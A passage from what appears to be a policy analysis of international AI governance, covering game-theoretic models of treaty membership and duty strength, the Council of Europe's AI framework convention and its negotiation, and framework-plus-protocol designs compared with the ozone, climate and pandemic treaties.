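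Spilker and Koubi, two of the same researchers, got a less encouraging result with a different method. They followed the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000, and concluded that "hard" treaties deter ratification, as does a requirement that a large majority of the legislature approve. In trade, Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that the trade-off affects the first agreement among a large group, whose members want different things, and they expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. A global AI treaty would be a first agreement, so by their argument it would face the trade-off.

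The evidence that precise duties reduce membership is stronger than the evidence that inspection does. The weaker support for the more specific A Coruña declaration fits this pattern. The finding on inspection needs the most caution when applied to AI, because an environmental treaty may require a yearly report on emissions, whereas inspectors checking a training limit might want to enter a rival's most valuable data centres.

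### Where AI differs from the model

The 20 states in the example are equal, but AI is concentrated in two countries. Suppose two large states can each restrain 8 units, and the other 18 share the remaining 4. A state still gives up 3.5 for each unit it restrains. If the large states value each unit at 2, because they have more to lose, then under an agreement between them each gives up 28 and gains 32. Neither can profit by leaving, since the other would then stop its own restraint. These two members would deliver 80% of all possible restraint, so it would matter little whether the other 18 joined.

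But if the large states value a unit at only 1, like everyone else, the result is reversed. Each would give up 28 to gain at most 20, so each would refuse even a treaty that all the others joined. The 18 small states would gain about 19 each from full cooperation, so in principle they could pay the large states for their restraint, though it is hard to imagine them paying the United States and China to slow down.

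Racing also brings a private gain. In Barrett's setting, an outsider avoids the burden of restraint without further harming the members' position, but in an AI race it also pulls ahead of them. If, in the example of 20 equal states, each state that restrains itself loses 0.2 to every state that does not, each member of a coalition of four would lose 2.7. At least seven states would have to act together before restraint left them better off, so a small group of committed states would find it harder to start alone.

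The gain from racing also makes a wide agreement harder to sustain. A state that left the full treaty would gain 2.5 as before, plus 0.2 from each of the 19 remaining states, for a total of 6.3. The penalty for leaving would therefore have to be more than twice as large.

Restraint on AI may not add up as it does in the example, either. The air gets somewhat cleaner if four countries cut their emissions, but if 19 countries refrain from building an uncontrollable AI system and the twentieth builds it, the restraint of the 19 may only have delayed the danger. Partial membership is then worth little. A shallow duty is also worth little if it merely makes all 20 states approach the danger more slowly.

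This can make cooperation easier. If all 20 states must refrain for any of them to be safe, a state that defects saves 3.5 but loses the whole benefit of 20. No state wants to defect if it trusts the others to refrain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as a "trust dilemma" of this kind. It argues that a treaty would probably need little enforcement if states are rational and trust each other even a little. Similarly, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

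The amount of trust a state needs in its rivals depends on how many states could build the system. With the figures above, a state should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a 17.5% chance that all the others will. If it has one rival, it only has to think that rival more than 17.5% likely to show restraint, but if it has 19 rivals acting independently, it has to think each of them more than 91% likely to do so. The agreement therefore becomes more fragile each time another country becomes able to build such a system.

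MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have members keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from states outside the agreement, so it does not rely on every state's consent. If members controlled the supply of chips and prevented smuggling, demanding duties could bind only those members and still cover most of the world's AI computing capacity.

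The argument so far assumes that states agree on the danger, and they do not. In the original example, a sceptical government that values each unit of restraint at 0.1 would receive 2 under full cooperation and give up 3.5. If negotiators cut everyone's duty to a fraction *d*, it would receive 2*d* and give up 3.5*d*, so it would still lose by joining. Weaker duties make the treaty less unattractive to a sceptical government but don't give it a reason to join.

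The sceptical state would need some other reason to join. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to share AI resources and technology with countries that are behind, similar to the assistance in environmental treaties. Suppose this help is worth 0.4 to the sceptical state. It would then accept *d* = 0.2, where it loses 0.3 from the duties, but refuse *d* = 0.5, where it loses 0.75. Wide membership therefore still limits how strong the duties can be, and the limit depends on how much help the keener states will give. This approach also suits poorer countries better than the leading ones, which already have the technology.

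### Joining and obeying

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, stresses that an agreement must both make states want to join and make members want to comply. He considers trade restrictions as a way to enforce participation and compliance, but warns that strong restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy.

A measure that deters cheating can also deter honest states from joining. Suppose inspectors catch half of all cheats but also wrongly accuse one honest member in 20. With a penalty of 10, the expected loss would be 5 for a cheat and 0.5 for an honest member. If the treaty were otherwise worth only 0.4 to a state that meant to obey it, that state would stay out. More accurate inspections would catch more cheats and deter fewer honest states, as long as they did not cost too much or expose too many secrets.

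*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) focuses on compliance, through devices built into AI chips that could report how the chips are used or block forbidden uses. In its simple model, two blocs can keep an agreement or defect and restart the race, and the most stable agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. Chips that only report would let a state defect suddenly, which seems dangerous, but if the reports arrived almost immediately, the defector might have only hours to achieve something decisive before the other side responded.

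Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models both decisions for a pause in frontier AI. Each of two countries chooses whether to enter, monitoring is costly, and a member can secretly advance, though the other can respond. They can sustain a pause if the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout costs no more than either country gains from cooperating, so the country that gains less determines how much monitoring the agreement can support.

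Gan finds that a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests, because a follower advances partly by learning from the leader and has less to learn as it catches up. This should reassure a leading country that fears losing its position. But the pause becomes harder to police over time, because as the supply of compute grows, a country that cheats can reach the level at which the leader paused sooner, which leaves the other side less time to react. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation is sustainable only through month 18.9.

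The exact month depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism is more general and is a problem for a narrow agreement that limits training but lets the stock of chips grow. Its members would need more and more monitoring to keep the same promise, until one of them decided that the pause was no longer worth keeping. The models also include only two sides in the race. If a third country could reach the frontier, the two would have to bring it into the agreement or prevent it from catching up, and a pause that satisfied both of them might still fail.

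## Binding principles with wide discretion in the Council of Europe convention

The states that negotiated the Council of Europe's AI convention had to choose between wide membership and strict duties, and mostly chose wide membership. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and states from other continents can join its conventions too. It opened this one, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, for signature on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention binds governments to a set of principles but lets each government decide most of what those principles require.

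### What the text requires

The convention has seven principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. They vary in strictness. Each party "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" accountability for harm to human rights, but on reliability it need only take measures "as appropriate". The article on safe innovation only calls on parties to allow supervised environments for testing new systems.

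The convention requires states to ensure that people whose rights an AI system violates have a remedy, but only as far as the state's international obligations already require one, and in a way that fits its own legal system. States must ensure that systems that could significantly affect human rights are documented, that the people affected can learn enough to contest a decision, and that they can complain to an authority. States must also "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

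Article 16 comes closest to ordinary safety regulation. It requires parties to adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must cover the whole life of a system and include monitoring, written records and, "where appropriate", testing before first use. Each party must also assess whether to ban or suspend uses that it considers incompatible with those values, so a government that considers live face recognition in the streets compatible with them would not have to ban it.

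The convention repeatedly uses the phrase "adopt or maintain", which gives states a good deal of freedom. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, a state can comply by keeping laws it already has, and its measures may include guidance with no legal force. The drafters also did not intend any provision to create new human rights obligations.

An outsider could most easily check the procedural duties. Each party must have at least one independent body, with enough powers and resources, to oversee compliance. Within two years of joining, it must also report to a Conference of the Parties, where the members will meet, on what it has done about AI in the public and private sectors. Checking whether a report has arrived would be much easier than showing that a state's transparency rules are not "adequate".

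### The bargain over private companies

Hoxtell reconstructed the negotiations from documents and interviews. Only the 46 member states could vote in the committee that wrote the text, but the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The United States was one of 11 non-member states that took part as observers.

The Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text that few states would accept. This position carried little risk for them because the EU was preparing its own AI Act, so a weak treaty would not lower standards at home. EU officials also knew that complying with the act would satisfy the convention. The Commission slowed the talks until the member states gave it a negotiating mandate in November 2022, so serious bargaining started only the following spring.

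The Biden administration hoped that democracies would agree on how governments should use AI, partly to strengthen their position against China. But Congress was still debating how to approach AI, and the president's order on it applied largely to federal agencies. American negotiators therefore said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and the companies working for them. An automatic duty to regulate all companies would have committed the United States to rules that the administration had no authority to impose. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the American position.

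The negotiators considered whether the treaty should cover private companies by default, with states free to opt out, or only where a state opted in. The Commission wanted the opt-out model and argued that excluding companies would "undermine the treaty's effectiveness". The American side insisted on the opt-in model and mostly won, but the Commission secured a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with companies. Hoxtell notes that this outcome let the United States sign without openly exempting its companies from a human rights treaty.

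Companies did little to oppose the treaty. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and others sent representatives, but private-sector attendance fell considerably after the committee released a consolidated draft in July 2023. American companies did not expect the treaty to impose new rules on them, and European companies would have to comply with the AI Act anyway. The drop in attendance is fairly good evidence that the draft would have changed little for them.

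Civil society groups wanted much more, including explicit bans and independent oversight. Governments kept them out of the drafting group and classified its documents, so the groups could not easily consult their members. Even so, Hoxtell credits the groups with the impact assessments in Article 16 and with language on environmental assessments in the explanatory report.

### National security

The two sides switched roles on national security. The United States wanted the convention to cover it, while the EU wanted it left out. EU member states consider national security their own responsibility. They had insisted on a similar exemption in the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The United States eventually agreed to leave it out, so each of the two main negotiators kept out the part it could least accept at home.

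According to Hoxtell, American officials had worried that a country with a poor human rights record, such as China, might join the treaty to gain respectability. If the convention covered security agencies, such a country would have to accept limits on them or stay out. The accession clause deals with much of this worry. A state outside the Council of Europe that did not help to write the convention can join only by invitation, after every existing party has agreed. China did not take part in the negotiations, so any party could keep it out. The accession clause does not address the Americans' other, broader argument that democracies should not exempt themselves in the name of security if the treaty was to set a worldwide norm.

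### How much the interviews establish

Hoxtell lists seven interviews, all from July and August 2025, more than a year after the negotiations ended. Two were with members of the committee's bureau, and one was with a government participant from an unnamed country. The others were with a Commission official, a civil society representative, an AI expert and someone from the private sector.

Because the drafting took place behind closed doors, interviews like these are useful for learning what participants remember and how they explain it. They are weaker evidence of a government's motives, especially when the speaker worked for someone else. For the point about keeping China out, Hoxtell cites only the civil society representative, who had no seat in the drafting group. The representative may well have heard it from American officials, but the account is still second-hand.

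Reporting from the time supports the main story. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (June 2023) reported that the United States had been trying to limit the treaty to public bodies since the first day, and had just presented an opt-in proposal in Strasbourg. It listed the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel as supporters, whereas Hoxtell lists Japan and not Israel. Both lists could be right, since positions may have changed during the talks.

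Neither source can show what the United States would have done if the EU had refused to concede. Negotiators have reason to present their preferences as limits they cannot cross, and those who conceded have reason to remember the concession as unavoidable.

### Article 3 step by step

Article 3 contains the results of these bargains. Suppose a company develops a face recognition system and offers it to several customers.

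1. If a city's police force buys the system, the convention applies in full. Paragraph 1(a) covers public authorities at every level, and private companies acting on their behalf.
2. If a supermarket buys it to spot shoplifters, paragraph 1(b) applies. The state must "address risks and impacts" from private actors, but it can choose how. It can apply the convention's main chapters to them, which contain the principles, the remedies and Article 16, or it can take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change the declaration at any time.
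3. If an intelligence agency uses it to protect national security, paragraph 2 allows the state not to apply the convention. The use must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The exemption follows the purpose of the activity, so ordinary police work stays covered as long as national security is not at stake.
4. While the company is still developing the system and has not made it available for use, paragraph 3 leaves the work outside the convention. There is an exception for testing that could itself interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, such as a trial on real passers-by.
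5. If the army uses it for national defence, paragraph 4 takes the matter out of the convention altogether.

In the second case, a state that does not opt in to applying the main chapters to companies still has a binding duty to address the risks they create. Hoxtell therefore goes too far in writing at one point that the treaty excludes private-sector applications. But the explanatory report accepts "administrative and voluntary measures" as ways to meet this duty. A government could perhaps comply by agreeing a code of conduct with the supermarkets, and other parties would have no clear standard for calling the code too weak.

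The convention allows only one reservation, which lets federal states limit what they promise on behalf of their regional governments. Governments have less need for other reservations because Article 3 already lets them decide what to do about companies and security agencies.

### Three declarations on private actors

Only three signatories have declared how they will treat companies. All three declarations appear in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's register entry for the treaty on Overheid.nl. Norway's, the simplest, says it will apply the principles and obligations in the main chapters to private actors.

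The EU makes the same promise, accepting the full set of duties for private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the Union, but says it will meet them "through the implementation of" the AI Act, which it has already passed. Other EU laws may contribute. If the AI Act required less than the convention on some point, the other parties could argue that the EU had to close the gap, and the EU could reply that it had already said in its declaration how it would comply.

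Ukraine chose the other route. It declares that it will take "other appropriate measures" to fulfil its obligation consistently with the convention's purpose, but does not name any. The declaration mostly repeats the wording of Article 3, although it appears to satisfy the formal requirement to choose between the two routes.

The difference could matter to someone whose bank uses AI to refuse a loan. In Norway, once the convention applied there, the state's duties on transparency, remedies and risk assessment would extend to the bank. Ukraine's declaration does not specify what measures it will take, so the applicant's position there would depend on what the government decides later. Ukraine might still adopt strong measures, and the convention's drafters expected states on this route to develop their approach over time.

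The government that fought hardest over this clause is among the other 18 signatories, which include the United States and the United Kingdom. None of the 18 has declared how it would use the clause, and they can wait until they ratify to do so.

### Signatures and ratifications

As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch register listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), which drew on the Council of Europe's table, also found in September that only the EU had ratified.

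To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of at least three months. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification doesn't count towards the three. Even if four more signatories had ratified on 23 October, the convention would not have entered into force until 1 February 2027.

Some websites say the convention is already in force. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) says that the treaty had passed the threshold and would take effect on 1 November that year, and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. The register, however, shows the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and does not list France separately.

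### Did the concessions buy membership?

Judged by signatures, the convention's mix of binding principles and wide discretion did fairly well. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom all signed the text they had helped to soften. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 signed. Ten of the 21 signatures came after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the change of government in Washington did not stop other states from signing.

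The concessions look much less successful when judged by ratification. None of the four governments that wanted the opt-in model has ratified. The United States has not renounced its signature, according to the register, but Hoxtell considers it "highly unlikely" to ratify under Trump. Trump also rescinded the Biden order on which the American position was partly based. At the Paris AI summit, Worldcrunch reported, Vice President JD Vance criticised Europe's regulation of technology as "excessive". The Trump administration is unlikely to favour a treaty that Commission President von der Leyen had presented as an extension of the AI Act.

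Only the EU has ratified the convention, and it already had a law that met most of the convention's obligations. The negotiators had left out national security to accommodate the EU. They also made a concession to the United States, which has not ratified.

The convention's light duties also failed to attract Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru, which took part in the negotiations but have not signed. States that took no part in the talks cannot join yet, because the Council of Europe can invite them only once the convention is in force. Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea, among others, have shown interest in becoming observers. For now, the shortage of ratifications in Europe keeps the treaty from spreading further.

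It is less clear why ratification has been slow. The delay may be routine. In Britain, for example, the government must first lay a treaty before Parliament, as Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* explains. Two years is not long for a treaty. Portfolio offers another explanation. Signing already lets a government say that it supports human rights in AI, while ratifying would help to start the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually build shared expectations about what the principles mean. The article reports that Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning that its form is binding but its effect so far is mainly to send a signal. If governments are hesitating for this reason, they must think the convention could eventually constrain them, which would make it less empty than its critics suppose.

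Nobody can know whether a stricter text would have done worse. The United States would probably have rejected it, but may stay out of the present one anyway. If it does, the EU will have given up automatic coverage of companies mainly to keep Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, which might have accepted more if the United States had not been leading the opposition. The concession would be difficult to reverse, because an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it.

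### The case for and against the compromise

Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiating committee, defended the compromise. Hoxtell quotes him as saying that AI governance had to be "binding yet flexible", so that states could fit their obligations to their own legal systems. The Commission had fought the opt-in model but praised the finished treaty. When the EU signed, von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", according to Eunews. That was an overstatement, because the AI Act imposes detailed duties on companies, while the convention lets each state decide whether to impose any.

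AlgorithmWatch, a civil society group, warned before the text was final that leaving companies out "would send a dangerous signal". Other groups argued that most risks to human rights and democracy come from the private sector. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly welcomed the text but regretted that it "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the private-sector provision a "get-out clause". The barristers at Doughty Street Chambers complain more generally that the language is mostly "encouragement and promotion" instead of precise legal rights.

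The critics are right that an individual could rarely use the text to prove that a state had broken its commitments, and that the exemptions cover some of the uses of AI most likely to violate rights. But the treaty they preferred also needed members, and the governments with a vote showed little interest in it. Schneider's argument is mainly about what states would accept. It depends on signatories ratifying the convention and then taking its principles seriously, and so far there has been only one ratification.

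Hoxtell is hopeful about the treaty because of an earlier Council of Europe agreement, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which has gained members around the world and lasted for more than two decades. Hoxtell attributes its survival to its basis in principles instead of particular technologies. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because the Budapest Convention also requires its parties to criminalize specific acts, such as breaking into a computer system. A government that joins therefore knows what law it has to pass. The AI convention is also neutral about technology, but few of its duties are this definite.

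## Agreeing on principles first and adding duties by protocol

The Council of Europe's AI convention is a framework convention, a type of treaty governments use when they agree that a problem needs attention but can't yet agree on what to do about it. They accept broad principles, keep meeting, and add specific duties in later agreements called protocols. Supporters of this approach for AI hope that a weak text signed soon will become a strong one. Some earlier framework conventions did become stronger, but the one that did so fastest had advantages that an AI treaty may lack.

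### How a framework convention works

Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe what a framework convention usually contains. Some clauses state aims for the convention and every later protocol. Others impose general duties, such as taking "measures" or developing policies towards those aims. These duties bind the parties as soon as the convention enters into force, even if no protocol ever makes them specific. The rest create a conference of the parties, where governments negotiate protocols and coordinate how they carry out the treaty, and a secretariat to handle administration.

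Each protocol is a separate treaty. A party to the convention can decline to join a protocol, but a state outside the convention usually can't join one. Suppose an AI convention obliges its parties to "take measures to reduce the risks of advanced AI", and a protocol then requires them to report every training run above a certain size. A party that stayed out of the protocol would still be bound by the vague duty, but it would not have to report its training runs.

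Villalobos and Maas call the alternative the piecemeal approach, in which states negotiate a self-contained treaty on one issue, such as autonomous weapons. Such a treaty has detailed rules from the start but no process for producing further agreements. Treaties of this kind on weapons of mass destruction tend to have stronger means of implementation than framework conventions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, includes the duty to accept safeguards in its own text. Governments know what they are accepting when they join, but if the technology changes or a related problem turns out to matter more, states have to start negotiating again.

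### The trade-offs, and a hybrid

Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention is politically attractive mainly because it could prevent a split into rival treaties. Without a convention, they think the United States and its allies might conclude a treaty on the safety of AI models, with limits light enough to preserve their lead. China might then gather developing countries around a rival treaty that stresses sharing the benefits of AI and strict measures against its risks. A single convention could make vague promises on both subjects and assure every party of a place in later negotiations.

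They also argue that governments know too little about future AI systems to write good detailed rules now, and that multilateral treaties are very hard to amend, so a rushed text could fix the wrong rules in place for decades. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people can't foresee a technology's effects early on and find the technology hard to control once those effects are clear. But the dilemma only partly supports waiting, because a government that postpones detailed rules until it understands the technology may find that it can no longer impose them.

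However, governments may treat a general duty that was meant as a minimum as the most they need to do. They may ratify the convention and then refuse every protocol. A large but empty treaty could also crowd out better solutions by giving the impression that the problem has been dealt with. Villalobos and Maas add an argument from the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, who observes that states choose a framework because they are deadlocked. The same deadlock will probably slow the protocols.

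They propose a hybrid convention that would cover AI broadly but immediately regulate whatever states already agree on. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did something similar, with detailed rules on transporting waste and a later protocol on who pays for damage. Under the AI convention, an institution would verify compliance with the agreed duties from the start. If states refused, the convention could at least set up a basic verification system that the conference of the parties could improve without a new protocol. The convention would also list protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and would make access to markets or AI benefits depend on compliance.

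The hybrid works only if states already agree on enough obligations that can take effect immediately. Villalobos and Maas point to United Nations resolutions of 2024 in which all member states endorsed AI that is safe, respects human rights and benefits everyone. They suggest that the convention could therefore prohibit some advanced systems at once, including those capable of long-range planning. That would go far beyond the resolutions. A ban on systems capable of long-range planning would be among the hardest to negotiate, because companies now sell AI agents designed to plan and carry out long tasks.

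Even on principles, governments may agree less than the resolutions suggest. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared governments' statements at a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. A government can leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it, and Japan has signed the Council of Europe's convention. Still, the omissions suggest that human rights would be a poor choice for the part of a global treaty that needs immediate agreement.

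### The CIGI proposal

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, sets out a more complete design. The convention would commit states to "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI on behalf of all humanity. It might create only a conference of the parties and leave all other institutions to the protocols, so that states could agree quickly.

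The proposal sketches nine possible protocols. Three concern benefits: access to AI tools, the use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and the sharing of economic gains. Four address public safety risks, concentrations of power, highly persuasive AI and military use. The last two would give all countries a say in decisions about future AI, including whether to build systems that are as capable as people or that can feel.

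Cass-Beggs and colleagues would negotiate the protocol on public safety early, because the harm could be catastrophic and could come within a few years. No party could allow anyone under its effective control to develop or use an AI system that posed an unacceptable risk to the world. Parties would also have to enforce common safety standards and cooperate with inspections. The rules for a system would depend on which of four levels of risk it fell into:

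1. If the risk is negligible, there are no common restrictions, and each government regulates as it likes.
2. If the risk is manageable, developers and users need a licence. National authorities could issue licences under common standards, which might include outside safety tests and protection of the model's weights against theft.
3. If the risk is tolerable, only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system, so that companies and countries do not cut corners in a race to build it.
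4. If the risk is unacceptable, nobody may develop the system until better safety methods exist.

A council would make the political decisions, including where to set the limits and when to impose sanctions. A scientific commission would assess the risks, an agency would write standards and monitor compliance, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. The joint laboratory would be the fifth institution.

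The protocol's requirements would depend on how AI developed. If capabilities grew slowly and safety methods improved, most systems would need only national regulation, and few would have to go to the joint laboratory. If capabilities grew quickly and nobody knew how to control the resulting systems, even the laboratory would hold back. States would therefore sign without knowing whether they had accepted a licensing scheme or a halt to their leading companies' main work.

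The method for estimating risk would matter as much as the limits. When scientists disagree, the proposal would have regulators collect a reasonable range of estimates and act on the most cautious. Suppose estimates of the yearly chance that a system causes a catastrophe run from one in a million to one in a thousand. As a possible reference point, the proposal mentions that regulators typically require nuclear plants to keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. The system would fail that standard, although most of the experts might consider it safe. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect the rule to encourage developers to improve the science of measuring risk. The rule would also make deciding whose estimates count as "reasonable" extremely contentious.

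The proposal combines a light convention with one of the most demanding protocols anyone has suggested. A core group could adopt the protocol first, but it would do little for safety unless the group included the United States and China. Those two could negotiate limits without any convention. The convention would mainly give other countries a voice in decisions that affect them, and it might make them more willing to accept limits the two leading states had designed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that the technology for monitoring computing power needs much more research, and that they have not settled how to persuade states to join institutions that would constrain them.

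### Ozone, climate and pandemics

The hope that weak agreements will grow stronger rests largely on the ozone treaties. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer set no limits on any chemical, because the governments drafting it could not agree on any. They did agree to keep negotiating and to aim for a protocol by 1987. That year they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Within five years the parties had strengthened this requirement to a nearly complete phase-out by 1996.

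The climate convention started in a similar way and progressed much more slowly.

| Subject | Framework adopted | First specific duties adopted | Those duties in force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | March 1985 | September 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | January 1989 | 3 years 9 months |
| Climate | May 1992 | December 1997 (Kyoto Protocol) | February 2005 | 12 years 9 months |
| Pandemics | May 2025 | Annex unfinished | Not in force | Still open |

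Climate targets came to cover more countries, but their legal force weakened. Kyoto set binding emission targets for industrial countries only, and the United States never ratified it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers nearly every country, but each chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it. Villalobos and Maas cite a review of three decades of climate policy that partly attributes delayed emission cuts to the convention's lack of concrete obligations.

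The 1992 biodiversity convention resembles the climate case more than the ozone case. Its two best-known protocols entered into force ten and twenty-one years after the convention did.

The members of the World Health Organization (WHO) also postponed their hardest question, but doing so has delayed their whole agreement. They decided in 2021 to negotiate a treaty on pandemics and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. They left one part to an annex, which will set the terms on which countries share samples of dangerous pathogens and receive the vaccines and drugs that companies develop from them. The agreement cannot open for signature until the members adopt this annex, so no state is bound yet, even by the parts that everyone accepted.

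### Why ozone was easier

Governments accepted the first ozone limits in Montreal on strong but incomplete evidence, though the success on ozone is commonly explained by scientific agreement. In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists had reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which made the problem vivid. But researchers were still flying instruments through the ozone hole to establish its cause in the same month that governments met in Montreal. Governments accepted much stricter limits once the cause was clear.

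It also helped that a handful of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few factories to regulate and few firms to persuade. Those companies could also develop and sell replacements. DuPont, the largest, publicly backed international limits in 1986. Fossil fuels have far more producers and users, and in the 1990s the alternatives were expensive.

AI has few producers, as did the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer. But most CFCs were made in allied countries, whereas the leading AI companies are in two countries that consider each other military rivals.

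The comparison is less favourable on substitutes, although this depends on the duty. A company could still sell its product after complying with a protocol that required safety tests or reports of serious incidents, but if a protocol capped how capable a system could be, the company would have nothing equally valuable to sell instead. So an AI framework could perhaps add duties on testing and reporting fairly quickly, while limits on capability would face resistance more like the resistance to limits on fossil fuels.

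The three cases can't establish how much the framework itself contributed. Governments may have moved quickly on ozone because the problem was easier, in which case they would also have moved quickly with a self-contained treaty. Slow progress on climate may be due more to the cost of cutting emissions than to the choice of treaty. The history shows that a minimal agreement can lead to demanding duties, but it gives little reason to expect this where the underlying conflict remains.

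### Whether a framework could keep pace with AI

If governments adopted an AI framework in January 2028, specific duties would take effect in October 2031 on the ozone timetable or October 2040 on the climate timetable.

Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026) reports a United Nations panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can perform doubles every four to seven months. Suppose complexity means how long a task would take a person, and AI systems can do one-hour tasks when the framework is adopted. After the 45 months of the ozone timetable, they could do tasks of about 86 hours (two working weeks) if complexity doubled every seven months, or about 2,400 hours (more than a working year) if it doubled every four. The trend may not last that long, since the panel also warns that shortages of energy and good data could slow progress.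 But even at the slower rate, the duties would apply to systems very different from those the negotiators knew.

Supporters of frameworks reply that a standing body can act faster than governments starting a new negotiation. A conference of the parties already has members, procedures and a secretariat, so governments don't spend months deciding who will meet and where. Under the climate convention, the first conference launched talks in April 1995, and governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol less than three years later. A standing body shortens the negotiation but can't make parliaments ratify the result, and the protocol took more than seven years after its adoption to enter into force.

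The Montreal Protocol partly solved this problem. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers by a decision at their meeting, if necessary by a two-thirds vote that meets further conditions. The decision binds every party about six months later, without new ratifications. Only adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which each state can accept or reject. An AI convention could use the same procedure to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve, so that the limit doesn't become outdated.

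But states would have to accept this power when they joined, and that might deter the ones that matter most. A government outvoted on an ozone limit would have to change its refrigerators and spray cans, while one outvoted on an AI limit might have to stop work it considers vital to its security. The climate conference has never agreed on a rule for majority voting, so it decides by consensus, and a few countries can hold up a decision. An AI conference that worked this way would meet regularly but might add duties only as fast as its most reluctant major party accepted them.

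### Starting talks without a finished text

Some people object to governments negotiating an AI treaty before its technical terms are settled. They first want to know which chips to track, how to measure dangerous capabilities, and whether existing systems would be banned.

Some advocates of a treaty on superintelligence consider this a poor reason to wait. Governments rarely know a treaty's final terms when they start negotiating, because each side learns during the talks what the other will give up. Nuclear arms control developed through separate treaties on testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals, as states worked out different parts of a goal that most of them shared. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put nuclear energy under international control, came with a fairly complete design and failed. On this view, governments mainly need to agree that they face a common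 danger and that they can verify limits. They can then settle the details in the talks and provide for later updates. Governments that wait for a crisis before they start negotiating will also have less time to examine the options.

The same advocates use the pandemic treaty as a warning. Governments agreed in 2021 that they wanted a treaty, but they never settled on its purpose. Some wanted fair access to vaccines, while others wanted stronger health systems or supply chains. The advocates blame the weak result on the lack of a shared goal, not a lack of draft text.

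The example also supports the reply that a draft treaty can expose early the disagreements that a shared goal hides. The members of the WHO all seemed to want to prepare for the next pandemic, but their disagreement became plain when they had to write down what they owed each other. The Baruch Plan met a similar problem. The Soviet Union made a counterproposal with the same stated goal, but it and the United States could not agree on how to reach it, and decades passed before they accepted serious limits on their arsenals.

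It is also doubtful that governments share the goal of building no superintelligence until they know it is safe. Donmez (2026) reports in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* that Rein Tammsaar, co-chair of the July 2026 United Nations meeting, called the risks "very real" but said that governments should not "stop the innovation". The missing text is a weak objection to starting talks, since talks are how states would find out what they agree on, but a better objection to signing a binding framework before anyone has tried to write the first protocol. Negotiators could also work from existing detailed drafts, such as MIRI's.

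### What the United Nations has built so far

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies that could support a framework convention. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence.

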